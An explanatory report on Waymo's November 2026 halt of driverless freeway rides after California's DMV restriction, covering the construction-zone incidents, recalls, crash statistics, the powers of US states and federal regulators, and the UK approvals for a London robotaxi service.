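# Waymo's November 2026 freeway pause: effects on robotaxi regulation and on expansion abroad

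## What California ordered and what Waymo stopped

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are taxis that software drives and passengers hail through an app. It is by far the biggest robotaxi operator in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Its taxis are driverless, meaning nobody in the car is responsible for driving it. A car with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over from the software, is not driverless, even if that person never takes over.

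On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for self-driving cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California (the "freeway restriction"). Freeways are high-speed roads with controlled access, called motorways in Britain and expressways in Japan. On 17 November Waymo announced that it had stopped freeway rides in all its US markets (the "freeway pause"). Only the DMV can lift the restriction, but it has no say over when Waymo ends the pause in other states.

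### What a California permit covers

A car with Level 4 driving automation needs no human driver, but only within a stated operational design domain. This domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed or permitted to work. A Level 4 taxi may be competent on dry city streets at 35 miles an hour but unfit for a mountain road in snow.

A company needs a deployment permit from the California DMV to carry the public in driverless cars. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of its deployment regulations, requires the applicant to identify the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves, and to certify that they cannot do so outside it. A company that wants to add a type of road or a new area, or raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, must apply again and wait for approval.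 Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, records that the DMV approved a wider domain for the company on 21 November 2025, which includes San Diego and Sacramento.

A permit of this kind works like a list of approved driving conditions. The DMV can remove one and leave the rest, as it did with freeways.

Freeway rides were a recent addition to Waymo's service. The company announced public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, at first for a select group of riders, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). Freeway access made longer trips practical, such as from San Francisco to San Jose and its airport. Waymo added freeway rides in Miami and Austin within the year.

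### The incidents of 5 and 6 November

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. This is called a work-zone incursion, and it is dangerous because people on foot and slow machinery occupy lanes that are supposed to be free of traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

The next day a Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, usually to protect something further ahead. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the footage shows a California Highway Patrol officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. The clip spread widely over the following days. Potter gives exact dates for both incidents, while KQED's *‘Hazard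 to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places them loosely in the previous week. The incidents happened within days of each other, and the order followed at once.

The incidents required different driving skills. A work zone has cones, signs and barriers, which a car's sensors can detect and its software can learn to classify. During a traffic break, the lane ahead may be empty and the road unmarked, and the only instruction is the movement of a police car. Software that treats the police car as one more slow or erratic vehicle will try to get round it. This may have happened on Interstate 280, but that is a guess, because Waymo has not publicly explained the car's behaviour.

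Press coverage differs on which incident mattered more. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) presents the restriction as a response to the attempt to pass the Highway Patrol. The DMV's formal finding instead concerns construction zones, though its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the traffic break also contributed. The DMV probably had sufficient grounds for the order without the viral clip, but the clip may well have sped it up.

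### The order of 11 November

In a statement to news organisations, the DMV said it had determined that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The agency said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment are present. The order took effect on 11 November but did not become public until 17 November, when the San Francisco Business Times first reported it, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

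*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a California DMV release of 28 April, announced the agency's current rules. The rules normally require the DMV to give a company 30 days' written notice before it suspends, revokes or restricts a deployment permit. A company that asks for a hearing within ten days gets one before the measure takes effect. If the DMV makes a legal finding of "imminent hazard", it may act the same day.

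The rules also let the DMV impose restrictions milder than a full suspension. Under section 228.22, it may limit the number of cars, the hours of operation, or the operational design domain, with "road type" among the examples. It may also require a test driver or support staff in the car. Judging by its wording, this section closely fits the freeway restriction, though the DMV did not make that connection explicit in its quoted statement. Section 228.22 governs permits for public service, but its passage on immediate restrictions refers to a hazard from "testing". Section 228.24 allows the same immediate restriction for a hazard from deployment itself, so it looks like the stronger legal basis for an order against a working taxi service.

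The DMV chose a partial measure for Waymo, treating it more leniently than Cruise, a rival operator whose deployment and driverless-testing permits the DMV suspended in 2023.

Waymo could contest the order by requesting a hearing within five days of receiving it. The DMV would then have to hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, and the restriction would stay in force in the meantime. If Waymo received the order on 11 November, the deadline for a request was 16 November, the day before the public learned of the order. A request on that day would have meant a hearing by 7 December. In its public statement, Waymo mentioned working with the DMV but not challenging the order.

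The order changed Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), a report by the local news site MyNewsLA. The table shows the situation after Waymo added its own pause.

| Activity | Position after 17 November 2026 | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides on California freeways | Stopped | DMV |
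| Driverless tests on California freeways | Stopped | DMV |
| Driverless rides on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin | Stopped | Waymo |
| Freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel | Continue | Waymo; the order does not cover them |
| Rides on surface streets in all markets | Continue | Waymo; the order does not cover them |

Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) quotes Groveman as saying that the order forbids Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles" on California's freeways. Some news accounts describe the order more broadly, as a bar on all Waymo testing on those freeways. A car with a specialist in the driver's seat is not driverless, so the wording Groveman used leaves Waymo free to keep collecting freeway experience in the state. Potter reports that the company is still testing on freeways in this way but doesn't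 say in which states. Waymo has to produce evidence, and supervised freeway driving is the most obvious way to get it.

### What Waymo must prove

Before Waymo can return to freeways, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles and deal with them safely. The evidence must also cover "other roadway situations" that the cars are designed to handle. The agency will then assess what Waymo has corrected and decide whether to lift the restriction. The restriction will stay if the DMV finds that deficiencies remain or if new information points to a continuing hazard.

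These conditions cover more than the incidents that prompted them. Construction zones relate to the Route 101 incident and emergency vehicles to the one on Interstate 280, but "other roadway situations" is open-ended, so the DMV can raise problems that neither incident exposed.

The published conditions contain no numerical test, so nobody outside the DMV and Waymo can tell how many closures a car must handle correctly or whether simulation counts. The regulations do not specify this either. To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, and once the DMV is satisfied, it "shall lift" the restriction. The DMV therefore has wide discretion over what satisfies it, but once satisfied, it cannot keep the restriction for other reasons. By contrast, a company that applies to add a new road type to its permit must submit an updated safety case, a structured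 argument with evidence that the system is safe, and must have driven at least 25,000 autonomous test miles in the intended domain.

Under the rules, when the DMV requests information about an incident, it may demand material including a list of all incidents of the same type, the factors that caused them, video, the software version, and the steps the company has taken to prevent another. Waymo would have many similar incidents to list.

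There is no deadline for the DMV's review, and Potter notes that the agency has given no timeline.

### Why the DMV called the incursions recurrent

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a ramp closure and into a freeway construction zone, and the same thing happened five times on 19 April. The Washington Times (2026) takes this account from Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. The closures were planned and marked with signs. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review the events on 20 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The committee restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while engineers worked on a fix.

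It left freeways open elsewhere. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and continued through lanes under active construction. At least one had a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Waymo suspended all freeway driving the following day.

That was the first freeway pause of 2026, and it covered Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In a statement that SFist (2026) published on 22 May, Waymo described the pause as temporary and linked it to the cars' performance in construction zones. A day before the announcement, Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas. On this record, Waymo routinely withdraws from a road type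 or a city while engineers repair the software.

On 8 June Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. In a software recall, the company files a formal notice of a safety defect and then updates the fleet without bringing cars into a workshop. The update was simple in this case because Waymo owns every car concerned. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the filing and counted 3,871 units, all with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The software update began on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the agency's recall entry.

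NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two faults. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might enter and drive on at speed because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". How hard the repair is depends on the fault. The first requires better detection of signs and cones. In the second, the car may detect the cones and still drive between them because the software ranks another danger, such as a vehicle close behind, as worse. Engineers then have to change how the software weighs one risk against another, which can affect the car's behaviour in many situations unrelated to road works.

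The figure of 13 cases that Claims Journal and others cite comes from the filing. It mixes events and cars, adding six separate events in Phoenix to seven cars at one closure in the Bay Area. Counted the same way, the total after Burlingame was 16.

Waymo put its cars back on freeways in late July after making, by its own account, software updates and other improvements. A little over three months later, three of them were inside the closure on Route 101. This sequence explains the word "recurring" in the DMV's finding better than the number of incidents does. Waymo had identified the defect, reported it to the federal regulator and issued a remedy, and then the same kind of event happened again on a freeway in the same region. The DMV could hardly take the company's word that another software update would be enough.

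Potter quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They are few compared with half a million trips a week, but that description is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own recall report, which traces the spring incursions to a defect in software that thousands of cars shared.

It is unclear whether the DMV had already restricted Waymo once before November. Groveman referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after 18 May, which could mean that it had, but Waymo said in June that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" (Quartz, 2026). Both may be true, since companies often act voluntarily when a regulator is about to act, but the two accounts suggest different levels of pressure from the DMV. It is also unclear whether the June remedy failed or did not apply. The recall covered the fifth-generation system, and neither ABC News nor Potter identifies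 the system in the three cars near Burlingame. If they had the updated fifth-generation software, the fix failed. If they had a newer system, the fault may have carried over, or a new fault may have had similar results.

### The pause outside California

Waymo announced the freeway pause on Tuesday 17 November, the day the order became public. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) calls the pause a setback for a company pushing to expand rapidly in the United States and abroad. Waymo said it had restricted freeway operations in its other markets "to evaluate our performance".

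Waymo had offered freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California DMV's order had already stopped it in the first two markets, and Waymo's pause extended the stop to the other three.

Accounts disagree on how many areas Waymo served in total. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), a CNN report, gives five freeway markets out of 13 operating areas and attributes the figures to Waymo. Potter writes of 15 metro areas and Technopolis News of 15 cities. Thirteen is the better figure because it is the only one attributed to Waymo, and Potter's article names CNN as its source. The gap may come from counting cities instead of operating areas, some of which could hold more than one city, but this is a guess. The scope of the pause is the same under either count. Technopolis News overstates it by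 describing a halt to freeway rides across all 15 cities, since Waymo had no freeway rides in most of the places it serves.

Waymo has not explained in detail why it stopped in states where the DMV has no authority, but its experience in the spring suggests a reason. In April it restricted freeways only in Phoenix, where the first incursions had occurred, and a month later seven cars made a similar mistake in California. The defect was in shared software, so the restriction in Phoenix did not protect other places. If the November incursion has a similar cause, a car in Phoenix or Austin is as likely to enter a closure as a car in Burlingame, and it would have been awkward to keep carrying passengers on freeways there after a regulator had found an imminent hazard.

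Riders mostly lose time. Trips that would have used a freeway now take longer on surface streets, and some long routes, such as those to airports, become less attractive. The service as a whole continues, at more than half a million trips a week by the company's count.

According to reports from 17 and 18 November, both the restriction and the pause were in force, with no end date for either. No known report mentions a later change, but the order went unreported for six days, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that both were still in force in early December.

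### Waymo's crash statistics

Waymo immediately responded to the order by saying that safety is the foundation of everything it does and that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. More broadly, the company claims, as it has in earlier disputes, that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles. Those figures cover its "rider-only" miles, which its cars have driven without a human driver on board.

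Potter reports these percentages without giving the method of comparison or the types of road. A percentage reduction depends on the human crash rate chosen as the baseline, and human crash rates per mile differ a great deal between freeways and city streets. If most of the miles were driven on city streets, the result is weak evidence about freeway safety.

Most of Waymo's rider-only miles probably come from city streets. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, all before its public freeway service began. That service ran for about ten months, from November 2025 to May 2026 and from late July to November, in five markets at most, while the cars continued to drive on city streets every day. A figure for all rider-only miles could therefore stay excellent even if freeway driving were considerably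 worse than average.

Even a freeway-only crash rate would not address the DMV's finding, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the record and no crash. The 13 cases in the recall report, the three cars near Burlingame and the car on Interstate 280 would therefore lower Waymo's crash rate very slightly. The DMV found a hazard in which road workers were repeatedly exposed to cars moving at speed. Luck, the workers' alertness or the cars' last-second avoidance has so far prevented a collision, and crash statistics cannot show which.

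If the percentages are sound, they are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are not, on the whole, more dangerous than human drivers. But the DMV did not find that they were, and it left the surface-street service running.

A more relevant figure would be how often Waymo's cars wrongly enter a freeway closure when they encounter one, measured before and after each software change. Ideally, it would be compared with the same rate for human drivers, who also stray into work zones. For traffic breaks, the equivalent would be how often the car falls in behind the police. Waymo's 17 November statement includes neither figure.

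## Other US states and the federal government

Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Austin and Miami on the day the California DMV ordered its driverless cars off that state's freeways, although the agency has no authority over roads in Arizona, Texas or Florida. The company announced the pause on 17 November, but ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that a Waymo spokesperson told the Associated Press the halt had begun the previous Wednesday, 11 November. Publicity about the order cannot have prompted the halt, because the public learned of the restriction six days later, though the clip from Interstate 280 was already spreading that week.

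Shared software is the most likely explanation, though legal exposure was probably also a factor. If a Waymo car had hit a road worker in Austin on 12 November, the worker's lawyers could have shown that a regulator had told the company a day earlier that its freeway driving was an imminent hazard. The order had no force in Texas, but a Texas jury might still have heard about it.

Potter quotes Waymo as saying it is working with the California DMV "and other state officials" to resume freeway service. That could mean officials in other states, or other California agencies such as the Highway Patrol. Waymo has not reported any requests from Arizona, Texas or Florida.

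### Who can stop a robotaxi in Arizona, Texas and Florida

Under a 2021 Arizona statute, a company may run driverless cars once it has filed two documents. One is a plan explaining to police how to deal with a car that has nobody at the wheel. The other is a written statement to the Arizona Department of Transportation that the cars meet federal safety standards or have an exemption, can obey traffic law, can stop safely on their own if the system fails, and are registered and insured. The company certifies this itself, and the department does not approve particular types of road. To charge fares, Waymo also needed a permit as a ride-hailing company, which the department granted in 2018 and the state can withdraw.

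The best-known case of Arizona stopping an operator predates the statute. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. About a week later, Governor Doug Ducey directed the department to suspend Uber's tests, acting on the death and a video of it without waiting for a technical investigation. After Waymo cars entered freeway closures in Phoenix six times in April 2026, the company restricted its own freeway driving there, and no state order has come to light.

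Texas used to be about as permissive but has recently become stricter. Since late May 2026, a 2025 law has required companies to obtain authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before running driverless cars commercially. A company must declare that its cars meet conditions much like Arizona's and give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The department may restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if it finds that the cars endanger the public. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the law alongside two recent Waymo incidents: in March a car in Houston tried to go the wrong way on a carpool lane, and in April one drove into flood water.

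Florida has the lightest rules of the three. Its 2019 law lets a fully autonomous vehicle operate with or without a person aboard if it meets federal standards, can obey traffic law and can stop safely after a failure. A robotaxi network must carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. The law requires no operating permit and bars cities and counties from adding rules, so Miami could not close its freeways to Waymo. The Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles handles registration, and police can enforce traffic law, but the 2019 law created no procedure for restricting a robotaxi company whose software drives badly.

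A freeway-only order like California's would therefore have a fairly clear legal basis in Texas. Arizona and Florida never approved freeways separately, so they have no freeway approval to withdraw. Their officials would have to stop the whole service, negotiate, or ask the legislature for new powers. This is an inference from the general structure of the laws, and a determined governor might find another way, as Ducey did.

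No reports have emerged of officials in Arizona, Texas or Florida commenting or acting on the pause after 17 November. They had little reason to act, since Waymo had already stopped the freeway rides.

*Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* (Christiansen, 2026) reports that on the night of Friday 20 November, a Waymo car on a surface street crossed crime-scene tape into an intersection that police had blocked. Remote support staff guided it out. The mistake resembles the one on Interstate 280, where a Waymo car also failed to obey a police road closure. The freeway pause avoids high speeds, but it could not have prevented the Phoenix mistake, because a car can misread police instructions on any street.

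### What the federal regulator can do

NHTSA regulates vehicles and does not license taxi services. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the agency does not approve a model before it goes on sale. Those standards cover things like brakes and lights, but none yet covers how driving software should behave at a lane closure.

Traditionally, the federal government oversees vehicle safety, states license drivers and local governments regulate road use, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. Driving software does not fit this division because it is both part of the vehicle and its driver. Congress has not passed a law to settle who regulates it.

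NHTSA's main power applies after a problem appears. It can demand information, open an investigation and press a manufacturer to recall vehicles that have a safety defect. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can order a recall and defend the order in court. Most cases never reach an order, because a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must report it within five working days and provide a remedy.

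In early May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because a software defect had led some of them to drive onto flooded roads, the Miami Herald reports. A recall does not by itself stop the taxi service, and NHTSA issues no operating permit that it could suspend while engineers fix the defect.

Later that month, storms led Waymo to suspend service in Atlanta and three Texas cities. The recall had already documented the defect, but cars were still getting into trouble in floods. This does not prove that the remedy failed, because the permanent fix may not have been ready. The suspensions show that Waymo decided whether to keep its cars off the streets during a storm, even with a federal recall open.

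The work-zone recall in June followed a similar course, and the incursion near Burlingame happened after its remedy. In such cases NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether a remedy was adequate or covered enough vehicles, as it did in April 2024 for Tesla's recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance system. A query into Waymo's June recall could establish which software the three cars near Burlingame were running, which would help the other states as much as California. NHTSA is not known to have opened one since the pause.

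NHTSA might also learn of such events late. Its standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, but not incidents in which a car drives through a closure without hitting anything. The agency has to learn of those from defect filings, complaints and the press, or by asking the company directly.

### Federal rules and bills

Federal officials were already working on standards for autonomous driving behaviour before November. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency wanted to identify "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that he wanted standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. The agency planned to start by asking the public and the industry for comment,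 and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A rule on that timetable will probably come too late to affect the present pause.

Morrison had also told companies that month to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews, and he planned to meet developers about it. At the same time, NHTSA was removing obstacles for the industry. In June it proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, and it was also considering the requirements for mirrors. The two efforts are compatible, since a car without a brake pedal can still be required to prove that it stops for a fire engine. But the same small agency has to do both, and the proposal on pedals was further along than the standards for behaviour.

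US Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from San Mateo, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on 28 July. Supporters say it would set nationwide standards to keep autonomous vehicles from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). According to Maxwell's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026), the bill concerns what companies must do when their cars meet emergency crews at fires, crashes, road closures and other active incidents. This makes it narrower than a general set of minimum safety standards.

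The bill was a response to problems on city streets. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) lists stalled Waymo cars, flat batteries and tows, especially during the Fourth of July gridlock in San Francisco. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had welcomed Waymo onto the otherwise car-free Market Street a year earlier, stood beside Mullin at the announcement.

If Mullin's bill had been law in November, its standards would most likely have applied to the traffic break on Interstate 280, where police were managing the road. It is less certain that they would have applied to the closure on Route 101, because planned construction is not an emergency. The DMV based its formal finding on construction zones, so the bill would leave the central problem partly to the states.

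As far as is known, neither Congress nor NHTSA has publicly taken a new step in response to the pause. An agency can question a company for some time before it publishes anything, so early December is too soon to conclude much from the lack of public action.

A future federal standard could also reduce California's influence. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, if a federal standard covers an aspect of vehicle performance, any state standard for the same aspect must be identical. If NHTSA adopted a test for recognising lane closures, Waymo could argue that California could not hold cars that passed it to a different standard. California could answer that it was regulating where a company may operate, which is traditionally a state matter, and courts would probably have to decide.

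### Does a strict state protect the others?

Supporters of state-by-state oversight can cite the pause as a success. Waymo's cars run closely related software everywhere, so a demanding regulator in one state can find faults that also affect states without such a regulator. Drivers and road workers in Phoenix benefited from California's order, and Arizona spent nothing on it.

The opposing argument is that the California DMV is not accountable to people in Arizona and Florida, who have no vote over it and whose own legislatures deliberately chose lighter rules. If the agency can take Waymo's cars off freeways in Miami, it is setting national policy without a mandate. That policy might also be a bad one, because if Waymo's cars are safer overall than human drivers on freeways, a halt moves some passengers into more dangerous cars.

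The events of 2026 support part of the first argument. Waymo's local restriction in Phoenix in April did not prevent the Bay Area incursions in May. In November the company stopped freeway driving everywhere at once, so any similar fault in its cars elsewhere could no longer endanger freeway workers.

Waymo could have halted freeway rides nationally without California's order, as it did in May, when no state had publicly ordered it to stop. In July, Waymo decided for itself that its cars were ready to return to freeways, but events near Burlingame cast serious doubt on that judgement. Under the new order, the California DMV must be satisfied before freeway rides resume in the state, but Waymo could reopen its other three freeway markets at any time.

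This also weakens the complaint about accountability. The DMV did not order Waymo off Florida's freeways, and Florida can still allow it back. Waymo chose to extend the halt, under some pressure from its own legal and commercial interests. A company that uses the same software nationwide will often find it cheaper to satisfy the strictest state than to run different versions. The political scientist David Vogel called a related pattern the "California effect" in the 1990s, when the state's rules on car emissions were spreading beyond its borders. Whether the pattern is good for people elsewhere depends on whether the strict state has judged well. In November the DMV was responding to a repeated fault that Waymo had already reported to the federal government as a safety defect, so the charge of overreach is hard to sustain here.

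The protection is still fragile. The DMV will assess whether Waymo's cars can handle California's freeways, and its conditions do not require evidence about Florida cloudbursts or the frontage roads beside many Texas freeways. The DMV also does not have to share what Waymo submits, some of which the company may regard as confidential. A state that relies on California will learn the DMV's decision but may not learn the reasons for it.

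If Waymo resumes freeway rides in Phoenix, Austin and Miami while the freeway restriction is still in force, California's judgement will have little influence beyond the first weeks. If it waits for the California DMV in all five markets, the agency will have a strong say over freeway robotaxis nationally, regardless of its legal powers.

### States that have not yet decided

The pause comes while many states are still debating whether to allow driverless taxis. In New York, the largest of these states, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxi services in the state's smaller cities, outside New York City, but she withdrew the proposal on 19 February. Her spokesperson said that after talks with legislators and others "it was clear that the support was not there" (Kachwala, 2026, *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal*).

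Waymo said it was disappointed and would work with the legislature. It kept its New York City testing permit, which requires a trained specialist behind the wheel. The withdrawal meant that Waymo lost a route to paid service upstate, which might later have helped the case for allowing robotaxis in the city.

The proposal failed for lack of votes nine months before the freeway pause, and Hochul's office did not cite a safety finding. The pause could still matter if the idea returns, because opponents can now quote an official finding of imminent hazard, which they did not have in February. That month Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by Google and other technology companies, said autonomous vehicles were already reducing accidents in Arizona, California and Texas. Those are three of the four states where Waymo has now stopped freeway rides. Supporters can reply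 that most of the record comes from city streets, where the cars still run.

Elsewhere the disputes are mostly about jobs, congestion and competition. An Axios overview, which does not mention the pause, lists failed bills in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois, and reports that unions worried about drivers' jobs have helped defeat such legislation in many states. A bill in Washington, D.C., would cap the number of robotaxis and tax operators 15 cents a mile to discourage empty cars from circling. A New Jersey bill would require cameras plus at least two other sensors, which would rule out Tesla's camera-only cars. Uber wants laws that require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers. A work-zone incursion in California does not bear directly on these questions, though it may make undecided legislators more cautious.

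The clearest sign that the pause has entered a local debate comes from California. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that transportation officials in San Diego called for more local control over autonomous vehicles after the freeway restriction and a separate incident at a trolley station. Unlike the DMV's action, their demand would give cities powers that the state now holds. No similar use of the pause is known in New York or the other undecided states. Most state legislatures do their main work in the first half of the year, so the sessions that open in January 2027 will be a better test.

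### What a robotaxi service loses without freeways

Freeways matter most in places where homes, offices and airports are far apart. Before Waymo used freeways, some trips along the peninsula south of San Francisco took 45 minutes or more, according to *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026), and freeway driving cut those times sharply.

Avoiding freeways affects Waymo as well as its passengers, because each car can make fewer long trips. A 20-mile trip to an airport takes 20 minutes by freeway at an average of 60 miles an hour, but 48 minutes on city streets at 25. A car making such trips one after another could complete three an hour by freeway but only one and a quarter by street. Waymo would therefore need 2.4 times as many cars to carry the same number of passengers, and each car would earn less per hour unless fares rose. These speeds are illustrative,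 and a two-mile ride across a city centre would take no longer than before.

The damage therefore varies within a single market. Phoenix's main airport is a few miles from downtown, so a passenger from downtown can reach it by street without much delay. Someone from Chandler, in the south-eastern suburbs, has a much longer drive and more reason to call a human driver who can use the freeway. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* made this point about the earlier halt, warning that Waymo could lose commuters who dislike longer rides if its cars stayed off highways for long.

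Waymo's published totals are too coarse to show how many riders it lost then. The Miami Herald reported 500,000 trips a week in the spring and a target of a million by the end of 2026. In November the company still cited more than half a million. It had opened its service to more people in the meantime, which could hide a loss of riders on long routes. Judging by these totals, the taxi business as a whole seems able to survive without freeways, though growing to a million trips a week would be harder.

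The pause may also delay freeway rides in cities that never had them. In Dallas, Waymo opened its service to everyone on 4 August 2026, after carrying nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list. It was also preparing to serve Love Field airport. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) said that driverless tests would soon begin on the city's freeways, "the final step before offering these routes to public riders". The November statement mentions continued freeway testing only with specialists behind the wheel. If this applies to Dallas too, the city is back at an earlier stage of testing, and its airport passengers will take slower streets for longer than Waymo planned in August.

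## Britain and the planned London service

On 18 November 2026, the day after Waymo announced the freeway pause, the British car magazine Auto Express asked in a headline what the news meant for the UK. *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (Robinson, 2026) describes the pause as a temporary stop on motorways across the United States after "a spate of incidents".

The pause did not interrupt any British service. Waymo tests its cars in London with a person in the driver's seat and has no permission to sell driverless rides there. The pause could still affect whether those cars carry the public without a driver. That decision belongs to two government agencies and Transport for London (TfL), the mayor's transport authority, which also licenses the capital's taxis.

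Ministers, TfL and British road safety groups have made no known public comment on the pause since 17 November. They had little to respond to, because Waymo held no British permit to restrict. In the press, Robinson's headline is about Waymo's withdrawal, while Popa's (2026), on the European technology site The Next Web, leads with the regulator's ban: *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

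On 3 December the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, called on the mayor and TfL to study a model for self-driving vehicles led by public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). The Assembly's transport committee had asked for similar research in October, so this looks like a follow-up to its own report and not a response to Waymo's troubles.

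### The approvals a driverless taxi needs

A company needs three approvals before it can sell driverless rides in London: a listing for the vehicle, a permit for the service, and TfL's consent (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*).

Under a 2018 law, the transport secretary keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves vehicle types for British roads, handles the listing and must be satisfied that the car can safely drive itself in the London conditions it is designed to operate in. A robotaxi may also need a vehicle special order, which exempts it from some of the usual rules on how vehicles are built.

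The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* distinguishes piloting, which involves no safety driver, from trialling, which requires one who is "ready, able and willing" to take over. Waymo's current tests are trials. The agency expects companies to hold substantial discussions with officials before applying to run a pilot, so a company can be well into the process before it files anything.

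The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) issues the automated passenger services permit on the transport secretary's behalf. The permit allows a company to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles, with or without a safety driver. Applicants supply evidence on their finances, data management, safeguarding and accessibility, among other things. According to DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, the agency studies the documents, assesses the operation on site and inspects the vehicles before they enter service. It can do this while the VCA assesses the car. It also consults emergency services and the traffic authorities whose roads the service would substantially affect. The police could use that consultation to ask how a car responds to an officer slowing the traffic, but they have no veto.

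According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026), a permit may last up to five years, but the first ones, for pilots, will last about 12 to 18 months. An operator applies for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires. If that window applies to a 12-month pilot, the operator will have to apply after six to ten months of service. An operator with a poor record at roadworks would then have to explain it, even if nobody had suspended its permit.

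TfL is involved because it is a licensing authority. According to the government guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (31 March 2026), a service that resembles a taxi or private hire service needs consent from every taxi licensing authority in whose area it may run. Private hire vehicles are cars that passengers must book in advance, such as minicabs and Ubers. Officials decide whether a service falls into this group by asking whether ordinary taxi law would apply if the car had a human driver, as it plainly would to Waymo's service.

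TfL has six weeks to answer once it receives a written request for consent. If it does not answer, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

TfL can take its time, though, over the guidance it has promised on how it will judge requests. Its director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said in July that she did not think it was "in a rush" to publish. The six-week period in the consent rule does not depend on that guidance, so a company could apply without it. But the company would risk a refusal on grounds it had not foreseen, which may be one reason companies have held back.

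The requirement for consent from every authority in the service area also affects longer trips. Heathrow is inside Greater London, so TfL's consent would cover it. Gatwick and Luton airports are outside, so a taxi serving them would also need consent from other councils. Many of the trips that would most need a motorway therefore also require the most permissions, which gives a company launching in London good reason to postpone them, regardless of what happens in California.

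### A careful and competent driver

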